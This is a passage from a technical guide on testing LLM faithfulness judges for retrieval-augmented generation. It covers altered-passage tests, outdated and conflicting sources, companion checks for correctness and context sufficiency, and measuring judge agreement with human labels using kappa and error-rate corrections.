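The test was probably easier than SciQ because the lists covered local Czech and Slovak facts, and a judge won't reject a claim for being false if it can't recognize that the claim is false. DeepSeek mistook 45% of the false-list texts for true ones. The judges also read lists instead of passages, so a team that scores answers against passages still needs its own test.

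### Where outside knowledge must be allowed

Every judge needs some outside knowledge, such as what words mean, how to add and how many days are in a week. AWS also lets its Bedrock judge make easy inferences from "common sense knowledge", but the prompt doesn't define that term. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which tells the judge to accept reasonable inferences but reject added information even if it might be true.

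A workable rule is that the judge may use outside knowledge to understand the passage but not to add facts about its subject. The claim must still follow from the passage, with words taken in their ordinary meanings.

| Passage | Claim | What the judge must add | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans last 21 days. | Loans last three weeks. | A week has seven days. | Supported |
| Loans last 21 days. | A book borrowed on 10 February 2026 is due on 3 March. | February 2026 has 28 days. | Supported |
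| Take at most eight 500 mg tablets a day. | Take at most 4 g a day. | 8 × 500 mg = 4,000 mg = 4 g | Supported |
| Store between 2 °C and 8 °C. | Store in a fridge. | Fridges usually stay in this range. | Borderline |
| The library is in Lyon. | The library is in France. | Lyon is a French city. | Unsupported |
| Late returns cost 20 cents a day. The library closes on Sundays. | Sundays don't count toward the fee. | Some libraries don't charge for days when they are closed. | Unsupported |
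| The tablets contain ibuprofen. | The tablets reduce inflammation. | Ibuprofen reduces inflammation. | Unsupported |

The claim about France is less obvious than it may seem, because there is also a Lyon in Mississippi. A team that wants to allow well-known geography can say so in the rubric. The team should also decide in advance how to score cases like the fridge claim. Under the strict rule, the fridge claim is unsupported because some fridges run warmer than 8 °C, but many people would accept it as an ordinary paraphrase.

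"Common sense" is a risky phrase because it could cover much of what a language model has learned. Under Bedrock's wording, a judge could reasonably pass the claim about France, and one trained on some pharmacology might pass the claim about inflammation. A safer rubric lists the background knowledge the judge may use, such as word meanings, common abbreviations, units, the calendar and arithmetic.

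If the document defines a term, that definition replaces the ordinary one. For example, if the library's rules define a "day" as a day when the library is open, 21 days is longer than three weeks and the first claim in the table is contradicted.

The judge's output can also include a field for any outside fact the judge used to connect the passage to the claim. Reviewers can use these entries to add new rulings to the rubric. An empty field doesn't prove that the judge used no outside knowledge, since a model's explanation may leave out what influenced its verdict.

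### The altered-passage test

A team can adapt Lee and colleagues' design to test a faithfulness judge on passages:

1. Choose 50 passages that each contain a fact the judge already knows. To check this, ask the judge for the fact without showing it the passage. Use facts with one right value, such as a date, a price or a dose.
2. For each passage, write a claim that states the fact correctly.
3. Make a copy of the passage and change the fact wherever it appears. Also change anything that reveals the old value, such as an age calculated from a date.
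4. Write a second claim that differs from the first only in giving the altered value.
5. Pair both claims with both versions of the passage. This gives 4 × 50 = 200 cases.
6. Judge each case in a separate call, using the normal prompt and settings. If both claims appeared in one call, the judge could guess that one of them must be wrong.

The third step needs particular care. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) altered passages to test whether answering models used them or relied on memory. Their first version left the original values in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.

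The size of the change also matters. Qwen2.5-14B answered from memory in 8.5% of cases when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years, and in 17.6% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. Small changes are closer to the errors and updates found in real documents, while large ones are a harder test of whether the judge relies on the context. A test should include both and report their results separately.

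The correct labels should come from how the team built the cases rather than from a new human review. Abbas and colleagues asked three people to judge whether answers came from the passage or from memory. The majority disagreed with the constructed label on 20 answers, 18 of which gave the altered value from the passage. The researchers think the annotators treated obviously false answers as the model's mistakes even when they matched the passage.

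A small specialised checker may not solve the problem either. Abbas and colleagues tested a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It was no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the altered passages from answers given from memory, even though the passages no longer contained the remembered values.

In a made-up example, one of the 50 passages gives 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the altered copy gives 1899.

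| Passage | Claim | Right label | Correct verdicts out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | Supported | 49 |
| 1889 | 1899 | Contradicted | 48 |
| 1899 | 1899 | Supported | 41 |
| 1899 | 1889 | Contradicted | 43 |

For this test, "unsupported" can count as correct when the right label is "contradicted", because the judge has still noticed that the passage doesn't support the claim. The accuracy is:

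> original passages: (49 + 48) ÷ 100 = 97%
>
> altered passages: (41 + 43) ÷ 100 = 84%
>
> accuracy gap: 97 − 84 = 13 points

With the altered passages, the judge rejected nine supported claims and passed seven claims that were true but contradicted by the passage. A prompt that only made the judge stricter might reduce the second error but increase the first.

The 200 verdicts aren't independent, because each passage produces four of them. It is better to compare the two versions of each passage. Suppose the judge made one more error on the altered version for 14 passages, one fewer for one passage, and the same number for the other 35. If altering the passages made no difference, the chance that at least 14 of the 15 changes would be for the worse is:

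> (15 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁵ = 1/2,048

The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval based on the 50 differences is about 6 to 20 points.

A set of 50 cases can reveal a serious problem but is too small to rule out a minor one. If the judge made no errors in one set, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, again with 95% confidence. A judge that wrongly rejected 1.2% of supported claims, as GPT-5 did in Lee and colleagues' SciQ test, would get through 50 cases without an error about 55% of the time.

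Two additions make the results easier to interpret. The first is to delete the fact from each passage and have the judge score the original claim again. The correct label is now "unsupported", so these 50 extra verdicts test whether the judge passes true claims that are missing from the context. The second is to repeat the main test with invented names, which the judge should have learned nothing about in training. If the gap remains, the alterations themselves may be causing it, perhaps because they left the passage inconsistent.

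The gap doesn't show how far off everyday scores will be, because most real passages agree with the judge's prior knowledge. Suppose a team scores 1,000 claims, of which the context supports 900. Of the supported claims, 45 contradict the judge's prior knowledge, while 60 of the 100 unsupported claims are true and match it. At the error rates above, the judge would wrongly reject about 8 claims (18% of 45) and wrongly pass about 8 (14% of 60). The measured support rate would stay at about 90% despite about 16 wrong labels. The team would notice the problem only if it looked at individual answers, or if one type of error became more common.

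### If the judge fails

The most promising remedy is to try another model. In Lee and colleagues' SciQ results, the gap for random swaps ranged from 2.3 to 59.8 points across models, while the best prompt reduced GPT-4o's gap by only 14.6 points.

If the team has to keep its judge, it can add an instruction like this:

> The context may differ from what you know. If the context supports a claim, label it "supported" even if you think the claim is false. If the context does not support a claim, do not label it "supported" even if you know it is true.

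The team can also change the order of the output. In the model rubric, the judge gives a reason, then a quotation, then a label. Putting the quotation first may make the judge rely less on memory, since it has to find the relevant words before it starts to reason. The team could also try neutral label names and a second copy of the passage.

Each change to the prompt needs another test, preferably on new passages. A team that tries ten prompts on the same 50 passages may choose the one that scored best by chance.

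## What a context-only score cannot show

A judge could pass every test in the previous section, label each claim using only the retrieved context, and still give a high score to a wrong answer, because the score doesn't measure whether the passages were accurate, current or complete.

Two more facts about the library show why. It has extended its loans from 21 days to 28, but the search still returns the old rules. Late fees do stop at $10 per book, but that limit is on a separate fees page that the search missed.

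### Support and truth

The six claims in the library answer now fill all four cells of a table:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Up to 8 books; 20 cents per book per day; $3 for three books five days late | The loan lasts 21 days |
| **Not supported** | Fees stop at $10 per book | Members under 18 pay no late fees |

The judge is following its rubric both when it passes the outdated loan period and when it marks down the true fee limit. DataRobot's documentation for its faithfulness benchmark states that the benchmark deliberately counts a true answer as a hallucination if the context doesn't contain it.

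The context supports four of the six claims, and four of the six are true. The two rates match only by coincidence, because they count different claims. They are related like this:

> share of claims that are true = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the support rate, a is the share of supported claims that are true, and b is the share of the remaining claims that are true. For the library answer, this gives 4/6 × 3/4 + 2/6 × 1/2 = 4/6. A faithfulness judge measures only s. Suppose two systems both have an s of 0.9 and a b of 0.6, but a is 0.98 for the first and 0.8 for the second. They would get the same faithfulness score, although 94% of the first system's claims are true and only 78% of the second's are.

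The cap in the model rubric can make the mismatch worse. Suppose the system corrects its mistake about age and writes that members under 16 pay nothing. The context now supports five of the six claims, including the only false one. The score stays at 2 because the fee limit, though true, is a critical claim that the context doesn't support.

A faithfulness judge assesses only whether a passage supports a claim. *From Search to Decision* (2026), a survey of how models look for information, separates this from judging whether the evidence is enough and whether the source deserves trust.

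### Wrong or outdated passages

An outdated passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They asked models about each case with no documents, then again with a document that gave the old answer. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents, and the outdated documents overturned 74 of those answers.

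A faithfulness judge would have rated the wrong answers higher, because they matched the document. When the prompt didn't tell the models to trust the document, outdated documents overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's. Telling the models to follow it raised those figures to 66% and 75%. Teams use instructions like this to make answers more faithful, so adding one could raise the faithfulness score while making more answers wrong.

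Adding dates alone helps little. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and moved only the date of the question, so that the advice was still valid in one version and out of date in the other. The models' choices barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A document collection should therefore record when each document stopped applying, and the system should pass that date to the answering model.

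### Can the judge spot a replaced document?

A team might give the judge a record of which documents have replaced which and ask it to check whether each source is still in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), using 48 cases in which one RFC, a technical document published for the Internet Engineering Task Force, had replaced another.

Each item asked which document specified a certain topic on a certain date, and gave an answer that cited one document. There were four kinds of answer:

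| The answer cites | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| The old document, after its replacement | Replaced |
| The new document | No fault |
| The old document, before its replacement existed | No fault |
| Another old document, which a newer one amended but did not replace | No fault |

The last three identify judges that flag anything old. They are worth including because, in a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 replaced documents but also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that were correct as of their date.

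The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without the sentences that announced the replacement. The researchers counted a catch only if the judge gave replacement as its reason. When the prompt also included a correct record, all four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the record would catch all 48, so this result isn't impressive.

The researchers then deleted half the links, so the record wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as in force. These are the catches on those 24:

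| Judge | No record | Record with gaps | Same record, called an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with none, and most of the missed answers passed without comment. The result held when the researchers deleted a different random half of the links, although the two halves shared 12 cases. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped the judges catch few of the answers they had missed.

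The warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Of 48 documents that a newer document had amended but not replaced, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 6, up from none, GPT-5.5 flagged 8, up from none, and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 7, up from 4. The record was correct about these documents, so a judge that weighed it against the texts had no reason to flag more of them. The judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts, because they raised about as many false alarms when they had no record.

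Keeping the record out of the judge's prompt is safer. Code can look up each document in the record while the judge reads only the texts, and the harness can flag a document if either check finds a problem. With the faulty record in the prompt, Gemini caught 25 of the 48 faults, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught 33 each, and Gemma caught 23. Based on the published counts, splitting the checks would have caught 47 with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. The warning did about as well as the split with Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but caught only 29 faults with Gemma. The split would also have produced 6 to 9 false alarms on the amended documents, so someone would need to review the flags.

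These judges had fairly easy material, because a new RFC usually repeats the title and much of the abstract of the one it replaces. In the 15 cases where the titles differed, Claude caught 7 faults from the texts alone and Gemma caught 2. A contract amendment may look nothing like the original contract, so a team should test its judge on its own documents.

### Passages that conflict

If the library's search returned both the old and new rules, one passage would support "the loan lasts 21 days" and contradict "the loan lasts 28 days", and the other would do the reverse. A judge that follows the model rubric strictly would label either claim contradicted, while a judge that stops at the first passage that supports the claim would label either one supported. Either judge would give the right answer and the wrong one the same score.

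The rubric therefore needs a rule for conflicting passages. If the context shows which passage replaces the other, the judge should use the current one. If it doesn't, the judge should quote both and mark the claim as disputed, and the harness should report disputed claims separately. An answer that gives both figures and points out the disagreement is fully supported.

Models may find this label hard to apply. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in one fact-checking competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports a related weakness in its own checker, which can wrongly flag faithful answers when the passages disagree. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) uses one judge to assess how an answer handles a conflict and another to assess whether its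 claims have support. It tells the first judge to ignore factual correctness, so that an answer that handles a conflict well doesn't lose marks for some other fault.

People also miss conflicts when they see only the supporting evidence. In *eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people decided whether they could cite each sentence of an answer as it stood. Some sentences had evidence both for and against them, so the right decision was no. The table shows how often people judged those sentences correctly.

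| What readers saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The full documents, with no highlighting | 27.9% |
| Supporting sentences highlighted | 23.4% |
| Supporting and contradicting sentences highlighted | 51.9% |

The small drop in the second row could be chance, but highlighting only the support clearly didn't help. Human annotators had chosen the highlights, so a model's mistakes can't explain the result. A faithfulness report that prints one supporting quotation beside each claim may reassure reviewers in the same way. It should also print any passage that is evidence against the claim.

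### Evidence the search missed

Suppose the library lends new releases for only 7 days, but the search doesn't return the passage with that rule. A member who asks about a new novel might be told that books go out for 28 days. The retrieved general rule would support that claim, so the answer would score 5, but a member who kept the novel that long would pay a late fee. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of question answering about Mexican financial regulation, makes the general point that agreement with a context can't show whether the context contained the answer.

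Some tools give high scores even when the search returns nothing. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written without any passages scored 0.978 for faithfulness, compared with about 0.90 for answers written with retrieved passages. The researchers used DeepEval, an evaluation library whose faithfulness measure counts only contradictions, and no answer can contradict an empty context. The model rubric avoids this error, but it would still give the answer about new releases a 5.

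### True and useful additions

Answers that add true facts from the model's training can be better for the user and still score lower on faithfulness. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) compared systems that answered 47 scientific questions, each from ten supplied documents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers closest to the organisers' hidden reference answers, but their faithfulness scores were 0.56 and 0.55. Two systems built on the smaller Gemma-4-31B scored 0.74 and 0.78.

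Michaels and Johnson conclude that the larger models answered mostly from memory. That is plausible, but they used a single judge without checking its scores against human judgments, and it may have missed support somewhere in ten scientific papers. Similarity to the reference answers also doesn't prove that an answer is true. The study still shows that two reasonable measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

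One remedy, used in a faithfulness metric from Cloudserve Infotech, is not to penalise claims that any reasonable person already knows, such as the boiling point of water. This avoids some pointless penalties, but the judge has to decide what counts as common knowledge, and the exemption wouldn't help with the library's fee limit.

Looking up a sample of the unsupported claims is more useful. If many are true and useful, the document collection probably has gaps. Once the library's index includes the page about fees and the search returns it, the claim about the $10 limit is supported and readers can see its source.

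### Answers that admit a gap

A good answer sometimes has to explain that the documents don't cover part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with three-part questions. For example, a student asks whether a foreign degree qualifies for a course, what English score is needed and whether an average of 70% is enough, but the reference material covers only some of these. The test had 30 cases, and a judge gave a separate verdict on each part.

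When not instructed to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one sentence with instructions to use only the material and point out any gaps reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

Mohammadi also checked whether Ragas could score such answers. He had labelled 20 responses by hand, 15 as containing at least one unsupported claim and 5 as clean. His own judge matched his labels on 19 responses and Ragas matched them on 15, if any score below 1 counts as finding an unsupported claim. But Ragas scored all 20 below 1, so flagging every response would have given the same result. No other cut-off separated the clean responses from the rest.

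Ragas counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and statements like "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Mohammadi considers Ragas unsuitable when the context is incomplete by design, though he doesn't call this a flaw in a tool that measures whether a response stays within its context. The sample is small, and the only person who labelled it also wrote the rubric for the competing judge.

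The model rubric avoids these penalties, but it leaves every refusal unscored, justified or not, so a system that declines to answer half its questions for no good reason could still have a perfect average.

### The same question with and without the evidence

A paired test can show whether a system declines to answer at the right times. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 open-weight models each question twice, once with a context that contained the evidence needed for the answer and once with a context in which they had removed, blurred or replaced the key information and left the rest mostly unchanged. A model should answer correctly with the first context and decline with the second.

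The benchmark has 3,344 pairs. These are the average results for four of the models:

| Model | Right answer with the evidence | Declined without it | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 78% | 83% | 64% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77% | 77% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 81% | 43% | 34% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38% | 88% | 32% |

The last two models did almost equally badly overall, for opposite reasons. Qwen3.6-27B answered when it should have declined, and Olmo-3-7B often declined or answered wrongly when it had the evidence. Most models were more like Qwen, with 35 of the 39 answering without enough evidence much more often than they declined when they had enough. One of the four question sets uses passages that contradict well-known facts, which lowers the figures in the first column.

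All the models sometimes gave the right answer when the evidence was missing. Zhang, Peng and colleagues call this knowledge leakage, and in most model families it increased with size. The paired test counts those answers as failures to follow the instructions, although an ordinary correctness test would mark them as correct.

A team can build a small version from its own documents by finding questions that one passage answers and deleting the key sentence from a copy. The deletions in the previous section tested the judge, but these test the answering system. The team should also search the other passages for the same fact. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines how incomplete labels distort tests of when systems decline. If the harness lists only some of the passages that contain the answer, a better search may find it in an unlisted one, and the harness will wrongly count declining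 as the correct response.

### Why score against the context anyway

People can audit a context-only score, which is the strongest reason to keep it. A reviewer who doubts a label can check the claim against a few sentences in a minute, without being an expert on the subject. *Retromorphic Testing* says its checker will flag some true statements and miss errors that come from wrong passages, and describes this as an intentional choice for auditing. Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics* recommends optimising for faithfulness when answers must be traceable to their sources, as in compliance or legal work.

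Context-only scoring also works for facts that a judge can't have learned in training, such as what refund a company approved this morning or what one customer's contract allows. A judge that relied on its own beliefs would have to guess, and its beliefs would be out of date whenever a policy changed. If the context includes the current policy, the judge can check the answer against it.

The standard also doesn't depend on what the judge knows. Two judges trained a year apart may disagree about who runs a company, but they should agree on whom a passage names. In practice, judges don't fully set aside what they know, so this advantage holds only to the extent that they do well on the altered-passage test.

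A rubric has reason to penalise even a true addition, such as the $10 limit. The member would be glad to know about the limit, but she can't tell whether the system read it or guessed it. If 60% of a system's unsupported claims happen to be true, a reader who trusts them all will be wrong about 40% of them, and nothing in the answer shows which ones are false.

### Three companion checks

Each of these checks covers blind spots that the faithfulness score leaves open:

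| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Current reference answers for a sample of questions | Wrong or outdated passages, missed evidence, true additions |
| Sufficiency of context | The question and the retrieved context | Missed evidence, refusals that were or weren't justified |
| Currency of sources | Dates of validity or a record of replacements | Outdated passages |

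Correctness is the broadest check, but it takes the most work because the team also has to keep its reference answers up to date. If the library forgets to change "21 days" in its reference answers, the check will score answers against the old rule. A few hundred questions that represent real traffic are more useful than thousands of outdated ones.

To judge sufficiency, a rater reads the question and the passages but not the answer. Joren and colleagues tested several automatic raters on 115 labelled examples and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency accurately. For a smaller model that couldn't take the whole context, they split the passages into chunks and called the context sufficient if any one chunk was. This saves money, but it can mark a context insufficient when the answer depends on facts in two different chunks.

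The retrieval judge in *The RAT* (2026) replies only "Yes" or "No", without an explanation. A prompt that covers each part of the question would be more informative:

> You will receive a question and some passages, but no answer. For each part of the question, decide whether a careful reader could answer it from these passages alone. Copy the words that answer it, or write "missing". Do not use outside knowledge, and do not judge whether the passages are true.

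Passages marked as relevant shouldn't automatically count as sufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites Joren and colleagues' finding that many contexts annotated as the right ones for a question didn't contain enough information to answer it.

Code can do most of the checking for out-of-date documents. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation library that checks, among other things, whether each document was current on the date of the decision, whether the search found a complete set of evidence and whether the system declined exactly when it should. None of these checks uses a language model, but they require a dated copy of the document collection and people to specify which evidence is enough for each test question. If that information is missing, the check returns "unknown" instead of a failure. A document without dates should likewise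 count as unknown, not current.

### Reading the results together

The combination of results often shows where to look for the fault. In this table, context counts as sufficient if it contains enough for a plausible answer, even one that is wrong or out of date.

| Faithful | Correct | Context sufficient | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The system worked. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The passages are wrong or outdated, or the reference answer is. |
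| Yes | No | No | The search missed something, such as an exception. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model added true facts, or the judge missed the support. |
| No | Yes | No | The model filled the gap from memory and was right. |
| No | No | Yes | The model misread the passages or invented something. |
| No | No | No | The search failed, and the model should have declined. |
| No score | Declined | Yes | The model was too cautious. |
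| No score | Declined | No | The model was right to decline, but the search or the documents may need work. |

An answer can be faithful and correct even when the context is insufficient, for example if it answers the part of the question that the passages cover and states that the rest can't be answered. Whether that counts as correct depends on the reference answer, which should describe a good partial answer.

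The harness has to store the faithfulness and correctness results for each answer, because averages don't show how many answers are faithful but wrong. If 90 of 100 answers are faithful and 80 are correct, between 70 and 80 are both, so between 10 and 20 are faithful but wrong. If there are 10, the other 10 wrong answers are also unfaithful, and the answering model needs work. If there are 20, every wrong answer came from following the passages, and work on the answering model probably wouldn't help.

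The library answer has more than one problem. The passage answers both parts of the member's question, so the context is sufficient. The currency check shows that newer rules have replaced the passage, which explains the wrong loan period. The judge finds that the claim about members under 18 contradicts the passage, which is the answering model's error. The correctness check confirms the $10 limit, so the library should make sure its search can find the page about fees. The library should replace the old rules first, because every answer about loan periods depends on them.

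## Checking the judge against human labels

A team can reliably blame a bad answer on the search, the documents or the answering model only if the judge's labels are right. The altered-passage and rewrite tests check the judge on cases the team built for the purpose. To measure the judge's mistakes on ordinary answers, the team needs people to label the same claims the judge labeled.

### Building the labelled set

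The team takes a random sample of real answers and extracts their claims in the usual way. People then label each claim using the judge's rubric. They see the question, all the retrieved context and the claim, but not the judge's verdict.

A random sample contains few bad claims. If 5% of claims are unsupported or contradicted, 200 random claims will include about ten, which is too few to measure how often the judge misses one. The team needs to add more, for example from answers users complained about or from a weaker answering model. It shouldn't take them only from claims the judge flagged, because the judge has already caught every bad claim in that group and would seem to miss none.

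Inventing bad claims is quicker, but they are often too easy to catch. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of unsupported citations when the wrong passages were picked at random from the same paper. It caught only 37% of 71 harder cases, where people had found that a passage on the right topic didn't support the claim. A new threshold based on the harder cases caught 90% of them, but it also flagged about 46% of the citations in real output. Goo and colleagues recommend using about 200 labelled citations from the system that the team will monitor.

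Two people should label every claim independently. *Play Favorites* used three raters per answer and mixed in deliberately damaged answers as attention checks. The study removed raters who repeatedly failed these checks and had others redo their work. A more experienced team rated 210 of the answers, and the original raters matched its scores 91% of the time on average.

When two labels differ, the labellers discuss the claim. If they still disagree, a third person decides. The team should keep the original labels, which show how often people agree before discussion. It should also add each ruling to the rubric, such as whether "store in a fridge" follows from "store between 2 °C and 8 °C". The team should mark claims that remain arguable but keep them in the set, because removing them makes the judge look better than it is.

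The team has to hold back part of the human-labelled set while it tunes the rubric. Goo and colleagues compared two prompts for a small checking model on 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages. The first prompt had higher chance-corrected agreement with people on these pairs (0.46 against 0.33), but lower agreement on 802 fresh pairs (0.38 against 0.57). They had chosen the first prompt because it accepted more of the supported claims, and that advantage held on the fresh pairs.

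All the claims from one answer belong in the same part of the set, since they share a context. Any examples in the judge's prompt must come from the tuning part. If the team changes the rubric after studying the judge's errors on the unseen part, the next test needs new claims. A fixed portion of the set can also help the team detect judge drift later.

### People's criteria shift as they label

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. Most checked lists of names that the model had extracted from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the lists, but grading also changed their criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift.

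Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and some reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns. One participant gave some outputs a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, even though the outputs didn't seem bad.

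This was a small study of a loosely defined task. A rule that limits the evidence to the retrieved context leaves labellers less room for personal judgement, but borderline inferences still require some. For example, a labeller might pass the first few claims about fridges, then start rejecting similar ones after thinking about how warm some fridges get.

A practice round catches much of this early. One participant who had written criteria before grading said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) trained annotators on model examples and then ran a pilot of 350 tasks. Annotators had to reach 80% accuracy before starting the real work.

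After the practice round, the team can have people relabel their first 50 claims without seeing their earlier labels. If many labels change, their standard has changed. Whenever a ruling changes, someone should review every claim it affects, including those in the unseen part, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Otherwise, they may adjust the human labels to match the judge. Some of Shankar and colleagues' participants also wanted to grade one criterion at a time, which is another reason to collect support labels separately from opinions about style or completeness.

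Checking the judge continues after the first set of human labels. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites research that recommends keeping people involved as expectations change.

### Agreement, kappa and error rates

Here is a made-up test on 500 claims, to which the team has added extra bad ones:

| Human label | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Judge: contradicted | Total |
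|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 392 | 7 | 1 | 400 |
| Unsupported | 30 | 38 | 2 | 70 |
| Contradicted | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 432 | 50 | 18 | 500 |

Raw agreement is the share of claims that get the same label from both:

> (392 + 38 + 15) ÷ 500 = 89%

A judge may agree with human labelers at a high rate largely because both label most claims "supported". If people label 95% of claims "supported", a judge that gives every claim that label would agree with them 95% of the time without reading the claims or the context.

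Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of claims that people gave that label by the share that the judge gave it, and then adding the results. For the judge that always answers "supported", this is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so its kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 0. For the judge in the table, chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.864 + 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.036 = 0.71, and kappa is 0.62.

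Error rates for each label are more useful for deciding what to fix. This judge wrongly rejected 2% of the supported claims, but it passed 43% of the unsupported claims and a third of the contradicted ones. Its "contradicted" labels were correct in 15 of 18 cases, so a second judge should still confirm them before the cap applies.

Kappa has its own weakness, which is that it depends on how common each label is. The table below reduces the labels to "supported" and "not supported" and keeps the judge's error rates the same:

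| Share of claims that are supported | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.4% | 0.66 |
| 95% | 96.1% | 0.59 |
| 99% | 97.6% | 0.33 |

When one label becomes more common, raw agreement can rise while kappa falls, even if the judge hasn't changed. Two kappas are comparable only if they come from the same claims, or at least from sets with similar proportions of each label. In *Play Favorites*, all three human raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related chance-corrected measure, averaged only 0.28 because high scores were so common.

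Another option is to measure agreement on the flagged claims alone:

> agreement on flags = 2 × claims that both flagged ÷ (claims A flagged + claims B flagged)

Goo and colleagues compared three automatic checkers on 300 citations. Each pair agreed on 83% to 92% of the citations overall, but their agreement on flags was only 0.27 to 0.30. A team that reviewed only the flagged citations would get a very different list from each checker.

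For scores from 1 to 5, correlation with human scores isn't enough to show agreement. A judge that always scores one level lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. Weighted kappa is a better measure for these scores because it treats confusing 4 with 5 as a smaller error than confusing 1 with 5.

### Correcting the support rate

If the team knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, it can estimate the true support rate. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the judge labels "supported", which is 392 ÷ 400 = 0.98 in the example. Specificity is the share of all other claims that the judge doesn't label "supported", which is 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60.

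The judge's observed rate combines supported claims that it passed correctly with bad claims that it passed by mistake:

> observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If this judge labels 90% of a system's claims "supported", the corrected rate is:

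> (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.58 = 86.2%

Out of 1,000 claims, about 862 are supported, and the judge passes 845 of those. It also passes 55 of the 138 unsupported claims, for a total of 900. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the judge in the example, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 95%. The judge also shrinks differences between systems to 0.58 of their true size, so a real improvement of 5 points would appear as 2.9.

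The extra bad claims in the labelled set don't bias the correction, because sensitivity is measured only on claims that humans labelled good, and specificity only on those they labelled bad. But the bad claims must be about as hard to spot as those in real answers. If they are easier, the measured specificity will be too high and the correction too small.

Some judges are too inaccurate for their observed rates to be corrected. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when this number is small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the denominator is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one. No formula can recover defects if the judge never reports any. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study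 of AI agents that handle transactions, one judge reported no defects in a set where human reviewers confirmed 23.

### The uncertainty that the human sample adds

The corrected rate depends on sensitivity and specificity, and the team only has estimates of both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Without its small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

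> √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] ÷ (sens + spec − 1)

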